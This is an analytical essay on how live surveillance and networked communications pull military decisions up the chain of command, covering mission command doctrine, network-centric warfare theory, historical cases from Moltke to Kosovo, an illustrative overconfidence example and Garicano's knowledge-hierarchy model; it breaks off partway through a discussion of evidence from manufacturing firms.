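# How real-time surveillance and networked communications affect decentralized command

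## Mission command and the promise of network-centric warfare

Decentralized command leaves military decisions to the leaders closest to the action. Most Western armed forces say they follow a form of it called mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to do it. Yet these forces have spent three decades buying equipment that makes centralized control easy. Drones send live video, digital maps track friendly vehicles, and satellite links carry voice and text, so a general in a distant headquarters can watch a nine-soldier squad and speak to its leader. In *Decentralized Command and Control of High-Tech Forces*, Franz (2004) quoted a warning that a commander at almost any level could now apparently reach down and control a single soldier, and that doing so "misuses the technology." Franz, a US naval officer writing at the Naval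 War College, asked whether commanders would do it anyway.

### What armies mean by delegating

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on command and control, defines command as the lawful authority a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. It defines control as the regulation of forces so that they carry out the mission as the commander intends. In practice, control means collecting reports, issuing orders and coordinating units. Only the commander holds command, but a staff can do much of the work of control. The main echelons, or levels of the hierarchy, from smallest to largest are the platoon (a few dozen soldiers), the company, the battalion, the brigade and the division (ten thousand or more).

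The Army defines mission command as its approach to letting subordinates make decisions and decentralizing the execution of a plan, to the extent "appropriate to the situation." How much commanders delegate therefore varies. Breaching a minefield or landing troops by helicopter requires several units to act within minutes of each other, so the Army accepts tight central control for such operations. A pursuit needs much less central control. Commanders also weigh how well trained a unit is, how far they trust its leader, how much risk they can accept and how clear the legal position is. They remain responsible even when they delegate authority.

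Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that lets subordinates keep working toward the result when the plan no longer fits and no new orders have come. The Army wants commanders to write it themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph and make it clear enough that soldiers two echelons down remember it. Its manual offers Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman before the campaign of 1864 as a model. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources, but declined to give him a plan of campaign and left him "free to execute it in your own way." Grant still kept some oversight by asking to see Sherman's plan as early as possible.

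Commanders have three reasons to delegate decisions. First, subordinates in contact with the enemy often understand the fight better than anyone above them, and no single person knows enough to make every important decision or can keep up with the number of them. Second, a leader who can act at once may catch an opportunity that would be gone by the time a report had gone up the hierarchy and an order had come back down. Third, communications are likely to fail. The Army expects subordinates who cannot reach their commander to depart from their orders, within the commander's intent, and leaders who have never made decisions alone are poorly prepared to do so then.

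*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the countries that profess mission command, along with NATO, which has made it its overarching philosophy. It also notes that practice differs considerably between forces. Doctrine and practice can also differ widely within a single army. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, an article published before the 2019 manual, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the service's Training and Doctrine Command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere." Senior leaders in the article blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead, and nobody blamed live video. An army can fail to practice mission command for reasons unrelated to networks, so a gap between doctrine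 and practice is weak evidence against the technology.

### The four tenets of network-centric warfare

Network-centric warfare is the doctrine that linking dispersed forces by data networks turns better information into better fighting. American officers and Pentagon analysts developed it in the 1990s after watching businesses gain an edge from shared data. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who is usually credited with the term, and John Garstka set out the idea in a 1998 article. A year later, *Network Centric Warfare*, a book by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, defined it as a concept of operations that generates combat power by networking sensors, decision makers and "shooters," meaning the crews and weapons that engage targets.

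AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, traces a four-tenet version of the theory of network-centric warfare to a report that the Defense Department sent to Congress in 2001. Each tenet is supposed to lead to the next. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a 2005 booklet from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, repeats the tenets and calls them a "working hypothesis." That label is fair, because any one of them might fail to lead to the next.

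The first tenet is that a well-networked force shares information better. A fighter pilot's radar picture once stayed in the cockpit or was passed on in pieces by voice, but a data network can send it to every unit with a terminal. The second tenet is that sharing improves the information and gives units a shared awareness of the situation. Several radars tracking the same aircraft from different places produce a better track than any one of them could, and everyone connected sees the same result. Units usually get this shared awareness from the common operational picture, a shared digital display of friendly forces, enemy forces and events. *Network-Centric Warfare* (2004), a leaflet from the same Pentagon office, described a display that identifies the positions of friendly forces and the *known* positions of the enemy. A clean map makes it easy to forget that an enemy no sensor has found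 does not appear on it.

According to the third tenet, shared awareness lets units collaborate, speeds up command and makes self-synchronization possible. Self-synchronization means that units coordinate from the shared picture, without orders from above. Alberts and colleagues break it into four ingredients: two or more networked units, shared awareness, a set of rules describing the outcome wanted in various situations, and useful interaction between the units. In their simplest example, tanks report their fuel and ammunition automatically, and a supply unit with an agreed rule about when to act can send fuel forward before anyone asks. Because the rules replace orders, somebody has to settle them in advance.

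The final tenet is that all this dramatically increases mission effectiveness. The best evidence Alberts and colleagues had for the whole chain was a US naval experiment held with an exercise in Korea in October 1998. The task was to stop hundreds of small North Korean boats carrying special operations troops. Army helicopters, naval patrol aircraft, gunships and strike aircraft shared one operational picture and coordinated their attacks from the bottom up. By the book's account, they cut the number of boats getting through tenfold and finished in half the time conventional methods needed. The experiment mixed real forces with simulated ones, and the people reporting it were advocates of the theory. It is still a concrete example of the theory, and the task suited it because there were many similar targets, no doubt about which side they were on, and a goal that every crew understood.

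Other results in the book less clearly support delegation. Digital equipment cut the time an Army division needed to develop a plan from 72 hours to 12, and the time to answer a call for artillery fire from three minutes to half a minute. During a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, the admiral commanding the US Seventh Fleet and his subordinates used e-mail and video conferences to reduce planning from days to hours. But headquarters produced both the division plan and the fleet plan. A network can make a force faster and more effective while leaving decisions at the same level of command or moving them to a higher one. The four tenets don't specify which level should make decisions, apart from their mention of self-synchronization.

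### Where the theorists expected decisions to go

The theorists of network-centric warfare were confident that it would decentralize command. Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998) reports the admiral's view that large, complex enterprises work best when organized from the bottom up. He said commanders tended to synchronize forces from the top down, but networks would let forces organize themselves and better carry out the commander's intent. By 2005 he was running the Office of Force Transformation, and he wrote in the foreword to its booklet, "As information moves down echelon, so does decision making."

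Alberts and colleagues explained how networks would move responsibility to lower levels. A traditional order has to carry a lot of information because the people receiving it know little beyond what they can see. Once the network gives them the wider picture, the order can be reduced to a statement of intent, and their superior can spend the time saved watching for problems further ahead. Alberts and colleagues also expected some levels of command to disappear. By an old rule of thumb, one person can manage about five subordinates, give or take two, so large forces need layers of middle management, which slow information down. Better tools would let each commander handle more units, with fewer layers in between.

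This was close to mission command with better equipment, which explains why armies could adopt both ideas without feeling any contradiction. The book did qualify its claims. It said that networks would give commanders a broad range of approaches, including old ones, and that closer links between units were not always better. One of its main examples, the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, merges the radar data of ships and aircraft into a single air-defense picture. In one mode, the air-defense commander has centralized control over every connected weapon. In another, software assigns weapons to targets because there is too little time for a person to do it. So the theory's leading example could take decisions away from the individual ship. Each force can choose whether to use its network that way, and the theorists were predicting how commanders would choose.

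Some early critics worried that decisions would move too far down the chain of command. *The Problem with Network Centric Warfare* argues that the services' different cultures would lead self-synchronizing units to act at cross purposes, in some cases doing more harm than good, and that joint commanders should therefore blend several styles of command. The more persistent criticism is that decisions would move too far up the chain.

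### The argument that networks pull decisions up

Franz, who favored decentralization, acknowledged that networks weaken two of the reasons for delegating. Doctrine pushed decisions down because the leader on the spot knew more than headquarters did, and because passing details up and waiting for an answer took time. A modern headquarters receives data from all its units, from agencies outside the theater and from secret sources that the units never see, and it can reply in seconds. If headquarters does have the better picture, these reasons may no longer apply. Communications could still fail, but that danger does little to restrain a commander while the network is working.

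McMullen (2020), in *Tyranny of the Immediate*, reached a similar diagnosis from the Canadian Forces College. Digital command systems, he argued, increase what a headquarters can collect and process, and they also give it the means to direct scattered units during a battle. Each of these makes it more natural to decide centrally. The result that critics fear is decision up-creep, the movement of decisions to higher echelons than doctrine assigns them to, because higher echelons can now see and speak directly to the action. Their case, extended to artificial intelligence, comes down to five premises:

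1. Leaders who can watch an action as it happens, and can talk to the people in it, tend to intervene. (Peter Singer's name for senior officers who do this is "tactical generals.")
2. The distant view misleads them. It leaves out much that people on the ground can see, and it looks more complete than it is.
3. Senior leaders and their staffs cannot process the load of information that reaches them, so their decisions come late or rest on the wrong part of it.
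4. Subordinates who expect direction from above lose the initiative that mission command depends on.
5. AI systems that monitor events and report to senior leaders would repeat the pattern, drawing decisions upward in a crisis.

These premises support different parts of the argument, so it can fail in more than one place. If leaders with live feeds mostly leave their subordinates alone, there is little up-creep to explain. If they do intervene, the argument still depends on the claims about misleading views and overload to show that they decide worse than the people they overrule. A general who sees accurately and can cope with the volume of information may be right to step in. McMullen accepts this for cases in which headquarters does know more, and suggests low-intensity conflict and a nuclear standoff as possible examples. The claim about lost initiative can hold even when headquarters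 is right. A brigade commander could make every decision correctly for a year and still have lieutenants who wait for instructions when the radios go dead.

The premise about AI is a prediction based on an imperfect analogy with video feeds. Video feeds give a commander more to look at, whereas an AI system might also sort and summarize it, which would ease the overload and perhaps make it more tempting to decide from the top. Not all researchers expect centralization. Hepworth and colleagues, who study how soldiers and robots should work together, remark that command is shifting toward decentralization because of the growing volume of data in warfare. Cebrowski made much the same forecast in 1998.

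## How decision up-creep differs from legitimate oversight

A general can watch a firefight on a screen without taking a decision away from anyone, so critics of networked command need a way to tell when a decision has moved up to him. *The Issue of Decision Up-Creep in Network Centric Warfare* (Hakimzadeh, 2003) discusses up-creep among operational commanders, the senior officers who run whole campaigns and might be tempted to make tactical decisions about single targets and fights. Hakimzadeh, a US Navy officer writing, like Franz, at the Naval War College, accepted that a commander has the right to decide matters at any level of the force. He objected that a commander absorbed in tactical detail neglects the campaign, and that a networked force loses its speed if its members have to wait for the commander's decisions.

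As the Prussian army mobilized against Austria in 1866, an aide found its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, on a sofa reading a novel. Dwight Eisenhower was also reading a novel hours before the Normandy landings. Neither man could have directed the opening fights even if he had wanted to. A networked commander can, so he has to keep choosing to leave tactical decisions to subordinates.

Calling something up-creep implies that the decision used to be, or ought to be, made at a lower level. Not all of Hakimzadeh's examples show this. In one, US forces patrolling over southern Iraq planned a strike in response to an attack on coalition aircraft, then waited four hours for a drone to fly over the target. The video failed when the strike aircraft were a few minutes away, and the air commander called them off. Hakimzadeh conceded that this was a tactical-level decision, and he could only assume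 that the operational commander had approved it. The example is good evidence that a commander had come to depend on video, but not that a decision had moved up. His example from Afghanistan is better, because troops there had to ask US Central Command headquarters in Tampa, Florida, for guidance on the rules of engagement before they attacked.

The title of *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) inverts the "strategic corporal," a Marine general's phrase for a very junior leader whose actions can now affect the outcome of a war. In one case in the paper, a special operations captain was hunting an insurgent who had escaped a raid in Iraq when a brigadier general, four levels above him and watching drone video in Baghdad, radioed him to say where to put his unit and his individual soldiers. Up-creep doesn't require this kind of personality, because a rule that sends every request to a distant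 headquarters will move decisions up even if nobody there enjoys making them.

### Seeing, questioning, vetoing and directing

The political scientist Stephen Saideman (2017) points out that people tend to conflate two choices leaders make: how much discretion to give the people on the ground, and how closely to oversee how they use it. A superior can follow a captain's every move while leaving him wide freedom, or give him strict orders and never check whether he obeys them.

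Altmeier drew a similar line in *The perils of Network-Centric Warfare*, written while he was studying at the Canadian Forces College. He thought a prudent commander should seek all the information he can get, and that only "the intent to interfere" makes him a micromanager. But intent is hard to observe, and a superior who means only to help can still end up picking the target. It is easier to observe what happens to the decision when the superior sees, questions, vetoes or directs.

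Senior leaders can watch an operation without taking over its decisions, although someone has to supply them with information. During the war in Afghanistan, Central Command briefed Washington twice a day, and tactical commanders on the other side of the world rearranged their schedules to provide material for those briefings. Hakimzadeh thought it reasonable for senior leaders to want such updates and objected only when they used the technology to direct tactical actions.

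When a superior questions a plan, the subordinate has to explain it and may then change it or keep it. Before a raid, this can catch mistakes with little disruption. During the raid, answering takes attention from the fight, and a question from a general can easily sound like an order.

A veto stops an action without substituting another. Under command by negation, a subordinate can act unless his superior objects. If he needs permission, he must wait for an answer, and the delay can lose the opportunity even if nobody rejects the request. Officers complained to Singer of a "Mother, may I?" syndrome, and one Air Force officer recalled that potentially life-saving information sat in somebody's e-mail queue for six hours.

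Directing means the superior chooses the action himself. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, General Wesley Clark, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, had live drone video in his office. Altmeier retells a story in which Clark noticed three tank-like vehicles on the screen, telephoned his air commander and told him to destroy them. The story comes from the air commander, who had his own reasons to resent such calls. If it is accurate, Clark found the target, judged it and ordered the attack from his desk. Up-creep in the full sense means directing like this, or vetoing an action by withholding permission. Seeing and questioning make up-creep possible, but a commander can do a great deal of both without it.

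### The directed telescope

Long before they had video, commanders wanted to observe events without relying on their staffs. In *Command in War*, the historian Martin van Creveld called a means of doing this a "directed telescope," which a commander can point at any part of his force, or at the enemy, when regular reports are not enough. For most of history, commanders used people for this. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a US Army history of the idea, describes the trusted young officers they sent out to observe and report back.

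Napoleon found that his subordinates' reports lacked detail, left out morale and leadership, and were sometimes plainly biased. He told one aide to visit a corps and describe its infantry, artillery, wagons, stores and hospitals, along with any rumors. The aide's report bypassed the hierarchy, much as a drone feed does now, but the corps commander still ran his corps.

Observers of this kind have varied widely in authority. Griffin arranges them on a scale from passive to active, starting with couriers and collectors of information, then observers who evaluate a unit and recommend changes, and finally officers who can direct changes themselves. The British Army's Phantom service in the Second World War stayed near the passive end. Its patrols sat with forward units and radioed news straight to higher headquarters, often within half an hour of the event. Strict rules required them to report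 facts rather than their own conclusions and to cite a source in every message. One American commander in Normandy greeted his Phantom officer with roughly "What the hell are you doing here?" Most commanders came to accept the patrols as the war went on, partly because lower headquarters also got useful news from them.

Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French armies early in the First World War, gave his liaison officers far more power. These captains and majors inspected units, checked that commanders were carrying out their missions, and reported directly to him. Many commanders lost their posts after bad reports. Moltke is a more complicated example than Hakimzadeh suggests. He placed trusted staff officers with each field army to watch the fighting and write to him privately, which is partly why he could relax and read on his sofa. Griffin puts the Prussian staff at the active end of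 his scale, among those who could direct changes.

Robert E. Lee had the opposite problem early in the American Civil War, when he gave his generals simple orders and saw no need to check on them. After the Seven Days' Battles of 1862, he realized he couldn't know how his division commanders were operating once a fight began. He later asked the Confederate president for a corps of trained staff officers to make sure generals obeyed their orders. Because he had delegated without monitoring, he couldn't tell whether his generals were using their freedom well.

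Chet Richards even claims in *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods* that mission command cannot work without a directed telescope. He follows the American strategist John Boyd, who wanted leaders to assess what their people were doing but insisted that they "discern (not shape)" it. Griffin also favors the directed telescope and treats abuses of it as the exception. He chose his cases partly by what the Army's staff college library held, so his sense of how rare the abuses were deserves some caution.

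A drone feed makes up-creep easier than an aide on horseback did, because video arrives while the decision is still open and the general watching it has a radio or telephone beside him. The aide usually got back after the moment he described had passed, and the general could use his report to judge the unit or plan the next day. A Phantom-style rule that observers may report but not direct takes more self-discipline to follow when the observer is the commander himself.

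### From the telegraph to the *Mayaguez*

Singer argues that each new means of communication has tempted leaders to interfere. One of his weaker examples is the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which he says British generals "sipping tea" in England telegraphed daily plans to the front, but he names no general and quotes no order. Griffin found that the telegraph mattered in the nineteenth century for controlling whole armies, while corps and divisions seldom used it. A government could interfere with its commander in the field but had no wire to the regiments. Consistent with this, Burke (2016), in *We Preach Subordinate Empowerment, So Why Don’t We Practice It?*, quotes an unnamed Prussian general who complained of a "telegraph wire attached to his back." The telegraph moved decisions from the army commander to the capital, whereas today's critics worry about interference with captains and lieutenants,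 several levels further down.

The field telephone reached much further down the chain of command. J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and theorist, remembered officers in the First World War, from battalion to army commander, sitting in telephone boxes and talking when they should have been leading. Griffin blames overreliance on the telephone for the ignorance of British headquarters at the Battle of the Somme in 1916, where the army lost almost 60,000 men in a day and took several more days to grasp the scale of the losses. These generals could direct a battle without seeing it. Live video would have shown them some of what they were missing, and a theory that treats every new communications link as another step toward micromanagement leaves out this benefit.

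Singer writes that Adolf Hitler sent detailed radio orders to individual units on the Eastern Front and cut the army's "entire" command staff out of the war. Hitler's interference is notorious, but this is a strong claim, and Singer cites no particular order as proof. As a dictator, Hitler also had reasons to control his generals that had nothing to do with radios. Other German officers interfered in person. Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider* describes Erwin Rommel, often held up as a model of mission command, taking over from his regimental commanders at moments of crisis in France in 1940. Generals intervened this way before modern networks existed, but a network lets them do it without leaving headquarters, and to more units in a day.

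In Vietnam, helicopters let senior officers watch a fight while talking to the people in it. A company under fire could have its battalion commander circling overhead and the brigade commander above him, both asking for reports. An officer in the air could see targets that a captain lying in the grass could not, and direct artillery at them, but he could also start moving the captain's platoons around. The helicopter is the closest forerunner of the drone feed, and according to van Creveld's publisher, it is among the technologies that brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities.

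The *Mayaguez* affair is the most disputed of the cases. In May 1975 Cambodia's Khmer Rouge forces seized the American cargo ship, and President Gerald Ford sent troops to recover it and its crew. Singer repeats a story that the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he "just turned the radios off." Christopher Lamb, a defense researcher who wrote a book on the crisis, disputes the popular belief that presidential micromanagement caused the losses. According to HistoryNet's summary of the book, Ford gave his commanders wide leeway to plan and carry out the rescue, and the military botched it.

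An article from the U.S. Department of War, which also relies on Lamb, makes the story weaker evidence for either side. Ford managed the crisis directly through the National Security Council. The Pentagon, under Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, refused to issue orders to fire on all patrol vessels because the crew might be aboard one of them. It also cut back Ford's airstrikes on Cambodia to free aircraft to help the Marines fighting on Koh Tang island. Ford fired Schlesinger for insubordination, but Lamb believes the disobedience saved the crew's lives and reduced Marine casualties. Ford therefore gave specific and dangerous orders about boats and airstrikes, but left the assault to officers who handled it badly. One commander may well have switched off his radio, but that would not explain why air and naval gunfire support was so poorly coordinated.

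### The case for close oversight

Lamb later turned his doubts about the *Mayaguez* into a general argument in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (2020), a National Defense University paper. The paper reviews American civilian oversight of military operations since the Second World War and finds that too little oversight harmed strategic results far more than too much meddling did. Lamb thinks commentators drew the wrong lesson from the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s and the intervention in Somalia by treating them as warnings about micromanagement, when leaders had supervised both too loosely.

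This contradicts a story American officers often tell about Vietnam. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Controlling C3* blames the failure of Rolling Thunder, Lyndon Johnson's bombing campaign against North Vietnam, largely on micromanagement from Washington, and credits White House restraint for the greater success of the later Linebacker campaigns. The campaigns also differed in their aims and weapons, so the comparison alone can't establish that micromanagement was the main cause.

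Lamb also argues that a leader responsible for a mission has to know how it is going and step in when subordinates' decisions put it at risk, which sometimes means getting into detail. He gives examples of leaders who strongly condemned micromanagement but practiced it anyway because the job demanded it. Lamb supports the military's general preference for decentralized decisions but opposes letting it become a ban on detailed oversight, a tendency he calls a "deeply rooted cultural bias."

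He thinks the bias did damage in Iraq and Afghanistan, where senior officers seem to have been reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigade commanders. The Army's study of the Iraq war found that good tactics therefore failed to spread. This is probably his most telling example, because a general over several brigades could compare their results, which no single brigade commander could do. Hill and Niemi (2017) similarly complain in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that mission command starts from a bias toward decentralization and gives officers no tools for working out where control should lie.

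Lamb also advises officers not to assume that a request for information is an attempt at control. Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the invasion of Grenada in 1983, sent Washington a steady flow of information so that he could keep making his own decisions. His theory was that a well-informed superior is less likely to interfere, whereas critics of live video expect the opposite.

Most of this evidence concerns presidents and defense secretaries, but critics of up-creep mainly blame generals. Lamb partly agrees with these critics, holding that senior officers micromanage unproductively more than their civilian superiors do. Burke reports that Army leaders who praise mission command in public complain in private of rampant micromanagement. A strong taboo against micromanagement in an army therefore doesn't prove that it is rare.

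Hakimzadeh and Lamb agree more on principle than their titles suggest. Hakimzadeh cites a Naval War College textbook under which commanders should override subordinates only when a decision is unsound and could jeopardize the whole mission. Lamb would also require the right reasons for intervening. Leaders should step in only when they are convinced that their "broader field of vision" gives them insights that people further down lack. Lamb considers it harmful micromanagement to overrule a subordinate because of one's own past experience or some other bias. That rules out one of the most common arguments for intervening, that the general has done the captain's job and knows it better.

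Lamb's test supports some of Clark's interventions over Kosovo better than others. He reviewed every fixed target to limit civilian damage, and sometimes changed the aim point his subordinates had chosen. Clark had to hold together a nervous alliance of governments, and he knew better than any targeting officer which strikes might split it. His review of the target list therefore passes the test, at least for the sensitive targets. His intervention over the three vehicles is much harder to defend. Nothing in the story suggests that he knew more about them than the video showed, and his air commander could have watched the same video.

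The test is weak because the superior applies it to himself. Lamb asks leaders to be convinced that they see further, and the generals in Singer's stories were convinced. Singer thinks such officers often overestimate what they know about events on the ground, as when commanders watching live video during Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan took al-Qaeda fighters for Americans. A mistaken hunch can feel the same as a real insight, so the test works better for a later inquiry than for a general deciding whether to intervene. It would be more demanding if the general first had to say what he knew that the subordinate didn't. He could then often pass the information on and let the subordinate decide. He would need to take over only when there was no time to explain, when the information was too secret to share, or when the subordinate had heard it and was still about to wreck the mission.

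### The general and the compound

Singer opens his article with a four-star general who proudly described spending two hours watching video from a Predator drone. The general saw two insurgent leaders sneak into a compound of houses and other insurgents come and go, openly carrying weapons. He concluded that the compound was a legitimate target and that any civilians inside must have known what it was being used for. He ordered the strike and then decided what size of bomb the pilots should drop.

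The general was exercising oversight when he watched the operation, though this was an inefficient way to do it. Checking whether the target was legitimate was also oversight, since civilian deaths can damage a whole campaign and he expected to answer for them. If he had asked his officers how they knew who was in the houses, or stopped the strike until they found out, few critics of micromanagement could have objected.

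Whether the order to strike was up-creep depends on who normally gave it. Some forces reserve strikes that endanger civilians for senior officers, and a general who orders one under such a rule is not taking over a subordinate's decision. But Singer says that the general was doing a job "normally entrusted to junior officers." If so, the decision had moved up several levels. The general's reason was that he would be accountable, but commanders are accountable for everything their subordinates do, so that reason would justify taking over any decision. To justify taking over this one, he would have needed to know something about the compound, or the politics of hitting it, that his subordinates did not.

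The general's choice of bomb is the clearest case of directing rather than overseeing. A larger bomb endangers more of the neighborhood, so a general can properly insist that the blast stay inside the compound walls. Officers whose job is to match weapons to targets could then have picked the bomb. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that he knew more about this than they did.

Singer asks who was doing the general's job in the meantime. A captain whom the general has bypassed can't take over strategy and policy for him. The anecdote doesn't record what went undone during those two hours, and a four-star general has deputies and a large staff, so the harm may have been small. The harm would not be small if he led this way every day.

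When the general made the case for the strike himself, he also stopped serving as a check on it. His reasoning about the civilians was questionable, because armed men using a house doesn't make the people living there fighters, and some of them may have been children or had nowhere else to go. If a major had brought him that argument, the general could have challenged it. Because the argument was his own, anyone in the room who wanted to challenge it had to contradict a four-star general.

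## Why leaders who can watch tend to intervene

Before portable radios, a general had to ride forward, send a messenger or pass an order down through several headquarters to correct a platoon leader, and the platoon had often moved by the time the correction arrived. Generals with satellite links and drones can now bypass those headquarters and send orders to individual soldiers, as the technology news site Nextgov (2017) points out. In Armed Forces Journal's *Technology and leadership*, Dan Kuehl of the National Defense University called this a "5,000-mile-long screwdriver." He pictured a president in a White House bunker telling a pilot to hit one target instead of another.

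Leaders can now send questions as easily as orders. Burke, writing for Task & Purpose, notes that the highest general can instantly question the lowest private by e-mail or text. When intervening took half a day, a general had to think the matter was worth that time. Now he can act on a passing doubt, and most of the work falls on the person who has to answer him. Burke says many company commanders in the Second World War went on patrol with their platoons only to get away from their superiors' demands on the radio.

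Easy communication lets leaders intervene, and accountability gives them a motive. The Williams Foundation (2017), an Australian group that studies air power, argues that precision weapons have raised expectations and brought closer scrutiny of individual strikes, so senior officers who can intervene feel compelled to. Investigators will ask a general who watched a bad strike on video why he did nothing, while one who never saw it can say that he trusted a competent captain. A general who is watching may therefore step in even when he thinks the captain is probably right, because a mistake he watched in silence could hurt him more than one he made while trying to help. General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, urged leaders to accept some failure in order to avoid micromanagement, which Nextgov considered easier said than done.

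Career experience also inclines generals to intervene. A general has usually spent decades learning to fight and leading combat units, and much less time learning to negotiate with ministers or plan a year's fuel supply. He knows how to handle a firefight on the screen and will see the result within minutes, while a campaign plan may show no results for months. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on anecdotes about officers rather than systematic measurement.

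Live images also raise a leader's confidence. The general in Singer's story watched the compound until "he was certain." A leader who reads a report knows he is relying on what someone else saw, but video makes him feel that he has seen for himself, even though the camera covers one angle and carries no sound. If his confidence rises more than his accuracy, he can make worse decisions with the video than without it.

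### When better information lowers success

Suppose a captain repeatedly chooses between two courses of action and picks the right one 80 percent of the time. Her colonel, relying on voice reports, would be right 65 percent of the time. He knows both figures, so he leaves the choices to her.

Then the colonel gets live video. It really does help him, and he would now be right 75 percent of the time, but he believes he would be right 90 percent of the time. Because 90 is more than 80, he takes over, and the success rate falls from 80 percent to 75. The colonel is neither lazy nor careless in this example, and he knows more than he did before. (The numbers are invented.)

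The colonel does no better if he steps in only when he disagrees with the captain, since taking over a choice they agree on changes nothing. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 35 of every 100 choices. The captain is right in 20 of those and the colonel in 15, so he is right in about 43 percent of the disagreements. Given what he believes about himself, he would expect to be right in about 69 percent of them, so overruling her seems sensible to him each time.

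The colonel's overconfidence does harm because his true accuracy is below the captain's 80 percent and his imagined accuracy is above it. The size of his error matters only because it determines whether he rates himself above her. If he thought he was right 81 percent of the time, he would still take over, and a six-point error would do as much damage as a fifteen-point one. If he thought he was right 79 percent of the time, he would leave the decision to her and his error would do no damage.

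The result also depends heavily on how good the captain is. The table below keeps the colonel the same and changes only her.

| How often the captain is right | Who decides without video, and success rate | Who decides with video, and success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Colonel, 65% | Colonel, 75% | +10 points |
| 70% | Captain, 70% | Colonel, 75% | +5 points |
| 80% | Captain, 80% | Colonel, 75% | −5 points |
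| 95% | Captain, 95% | Captain, 95% | None |

Video helps when captains are weaker than their colonel, and makes no difference when they are so good that even an overconfident colonel defers to them. It does harm when captains are better than the colonel but not as good as the colonel thinks he is. If captains' success rates were spread evenly between 65 and 90 percent, video would lower the average from 77.5 percent to 75. An army that trains its junior leaders well therefore has more to lose from an overconfident colonel than one that trains them badly.

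If the video were good enough to raise the colonel's true accuracy to 85 percent, he would improve on the captain by taking over, even if he still overestimated himself. Leaders who can compare many units may be in this position. Lamb described such a case for the National Defense University, complaining that generals failed to impose successful tactics on brigades in Iraq. The video also does no harm if the colonel correctly judges his accuracy to be 75 percent, because he then keeps delegating and the success rate stays at 80 percent.

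Some of the example's simplifications favor the colonel. It assumes that he decides as quickly as the captain, that he has no other work to neglect, and that the video improves his judgment, although Marusich (2016) based its experiments on simulated command on earlier findings that extra information can impair performance. Another simplification works against the video, because the colonel could instead tell the captain what he sees and let her choose. If that raised her to 85 percent, the video would improve results without moving any decision to him.

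### Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies

Leaders can also centralize decisions without being overconfident. In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, easier communication moves decisions up the hierarchy even though everyone judges correctly. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide even matters of war and peace because he couldn't consult his government in time. Easier communication reduced him to something like a spokesman. Over the same period, nurses gained authority because better access to medical knowledge let them diagnose and treat complaints that used to need a doctor.

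In the model, each worker faces a stream of problems, some common and some rare, and someone in the organization has to solve each one. The organization can pay to teach the worker the answers, and it can let the worker refer problems to a manager, who knows all the answers but needs time to give them. The cheapest arrangement, which economists call management by exception, is for workers to learn to solve the common problems and refer the rare ones.

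The organization still has to choose how much to teach. Line the problems up from the most common, at 0, to the rarest, at 1, and let the worker learn everything up to a point *z*. Write *a* for the cost of learning a further stretch of the line, *h* for the time a manager spends on each question, *m* for the cost of the manager's time, and *f(z)* for how often the problem at *z* comes up. The most profitable *z* is the point at which

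*a* = *h* × *f(z)* × *m*

The left side is the cost of teaching the worker one more problem. The right side is the managerial time the organization saves because the worker no longer has to ask about it. If asking takes less managerial time, *h* falls and the saving shrinks, so only the more frequent problems are still worth teaching. *z* moves back toward 0 and workers refer more problems upward. If learning gets easier, *a* falls, rarer problems become worth teaching and *z* moves forward. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) wrote in an earlier draft, "Better communication pushes decisions up," and said that better access to information pushes them down.

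The shifts can be large. If problems become steadily less frequent along the line, so that *f(z)* = 2(1 − *z*), and *a* = 0.1, *h* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, the worker learns three quarters of the line and refers about 6 percent of problems. If *h* is halved, so that each question takes half as long, the worker learns only half the line and refers 25 percent. Managers then spend twice as much total time answering questions, because there are four times as many, though with other numbers the total could fall. If *a* is halved and *h* stays at 0.2, learning is easier and referrals drop below 2 percent.

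Satellite phones and live video make it easier for a captain to describe a problem to a general and for the general to answer, so they lower *h*. A digital map on the captain's tablet that shows where the enemy or the nearest artillery is lowers *a*. Military networks usually lower both, and an AI system could lower either. The model therefore yields no general prediction about networks, because the effect depends on which of the two a particular piece of equipment lowers more.

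Unlike the colonel's takeover, the centralization in this model is efficient. Workers ask their manager because that has become the easier way to get the right answer. If armies centralized only for this reason, decision up-creep would be a sensible response to better radios, and doctrine would be out of date.

### Evidence from manufacturing firms

Bloom and colleagues tested the model on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and published the final version in *Management Science* in 2014. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees and talked to each for about 45 minutes. The interviewers scored the answers without the managers' knowledge and knew nothing about how well the firms were doing. Data on the technology each firm used came from a commercial database.

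To measure a plant manager's autonomy, the interviewers asked how much the manager could invest without approval from corporate headquarters. They also asked who really made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing, with answers ranging from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the plant manager does). Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. To measure workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work and who assigned tasks, and counted workers as autonomous only if they mostly controlled both, which was true in fewer than 8 percent of firms.

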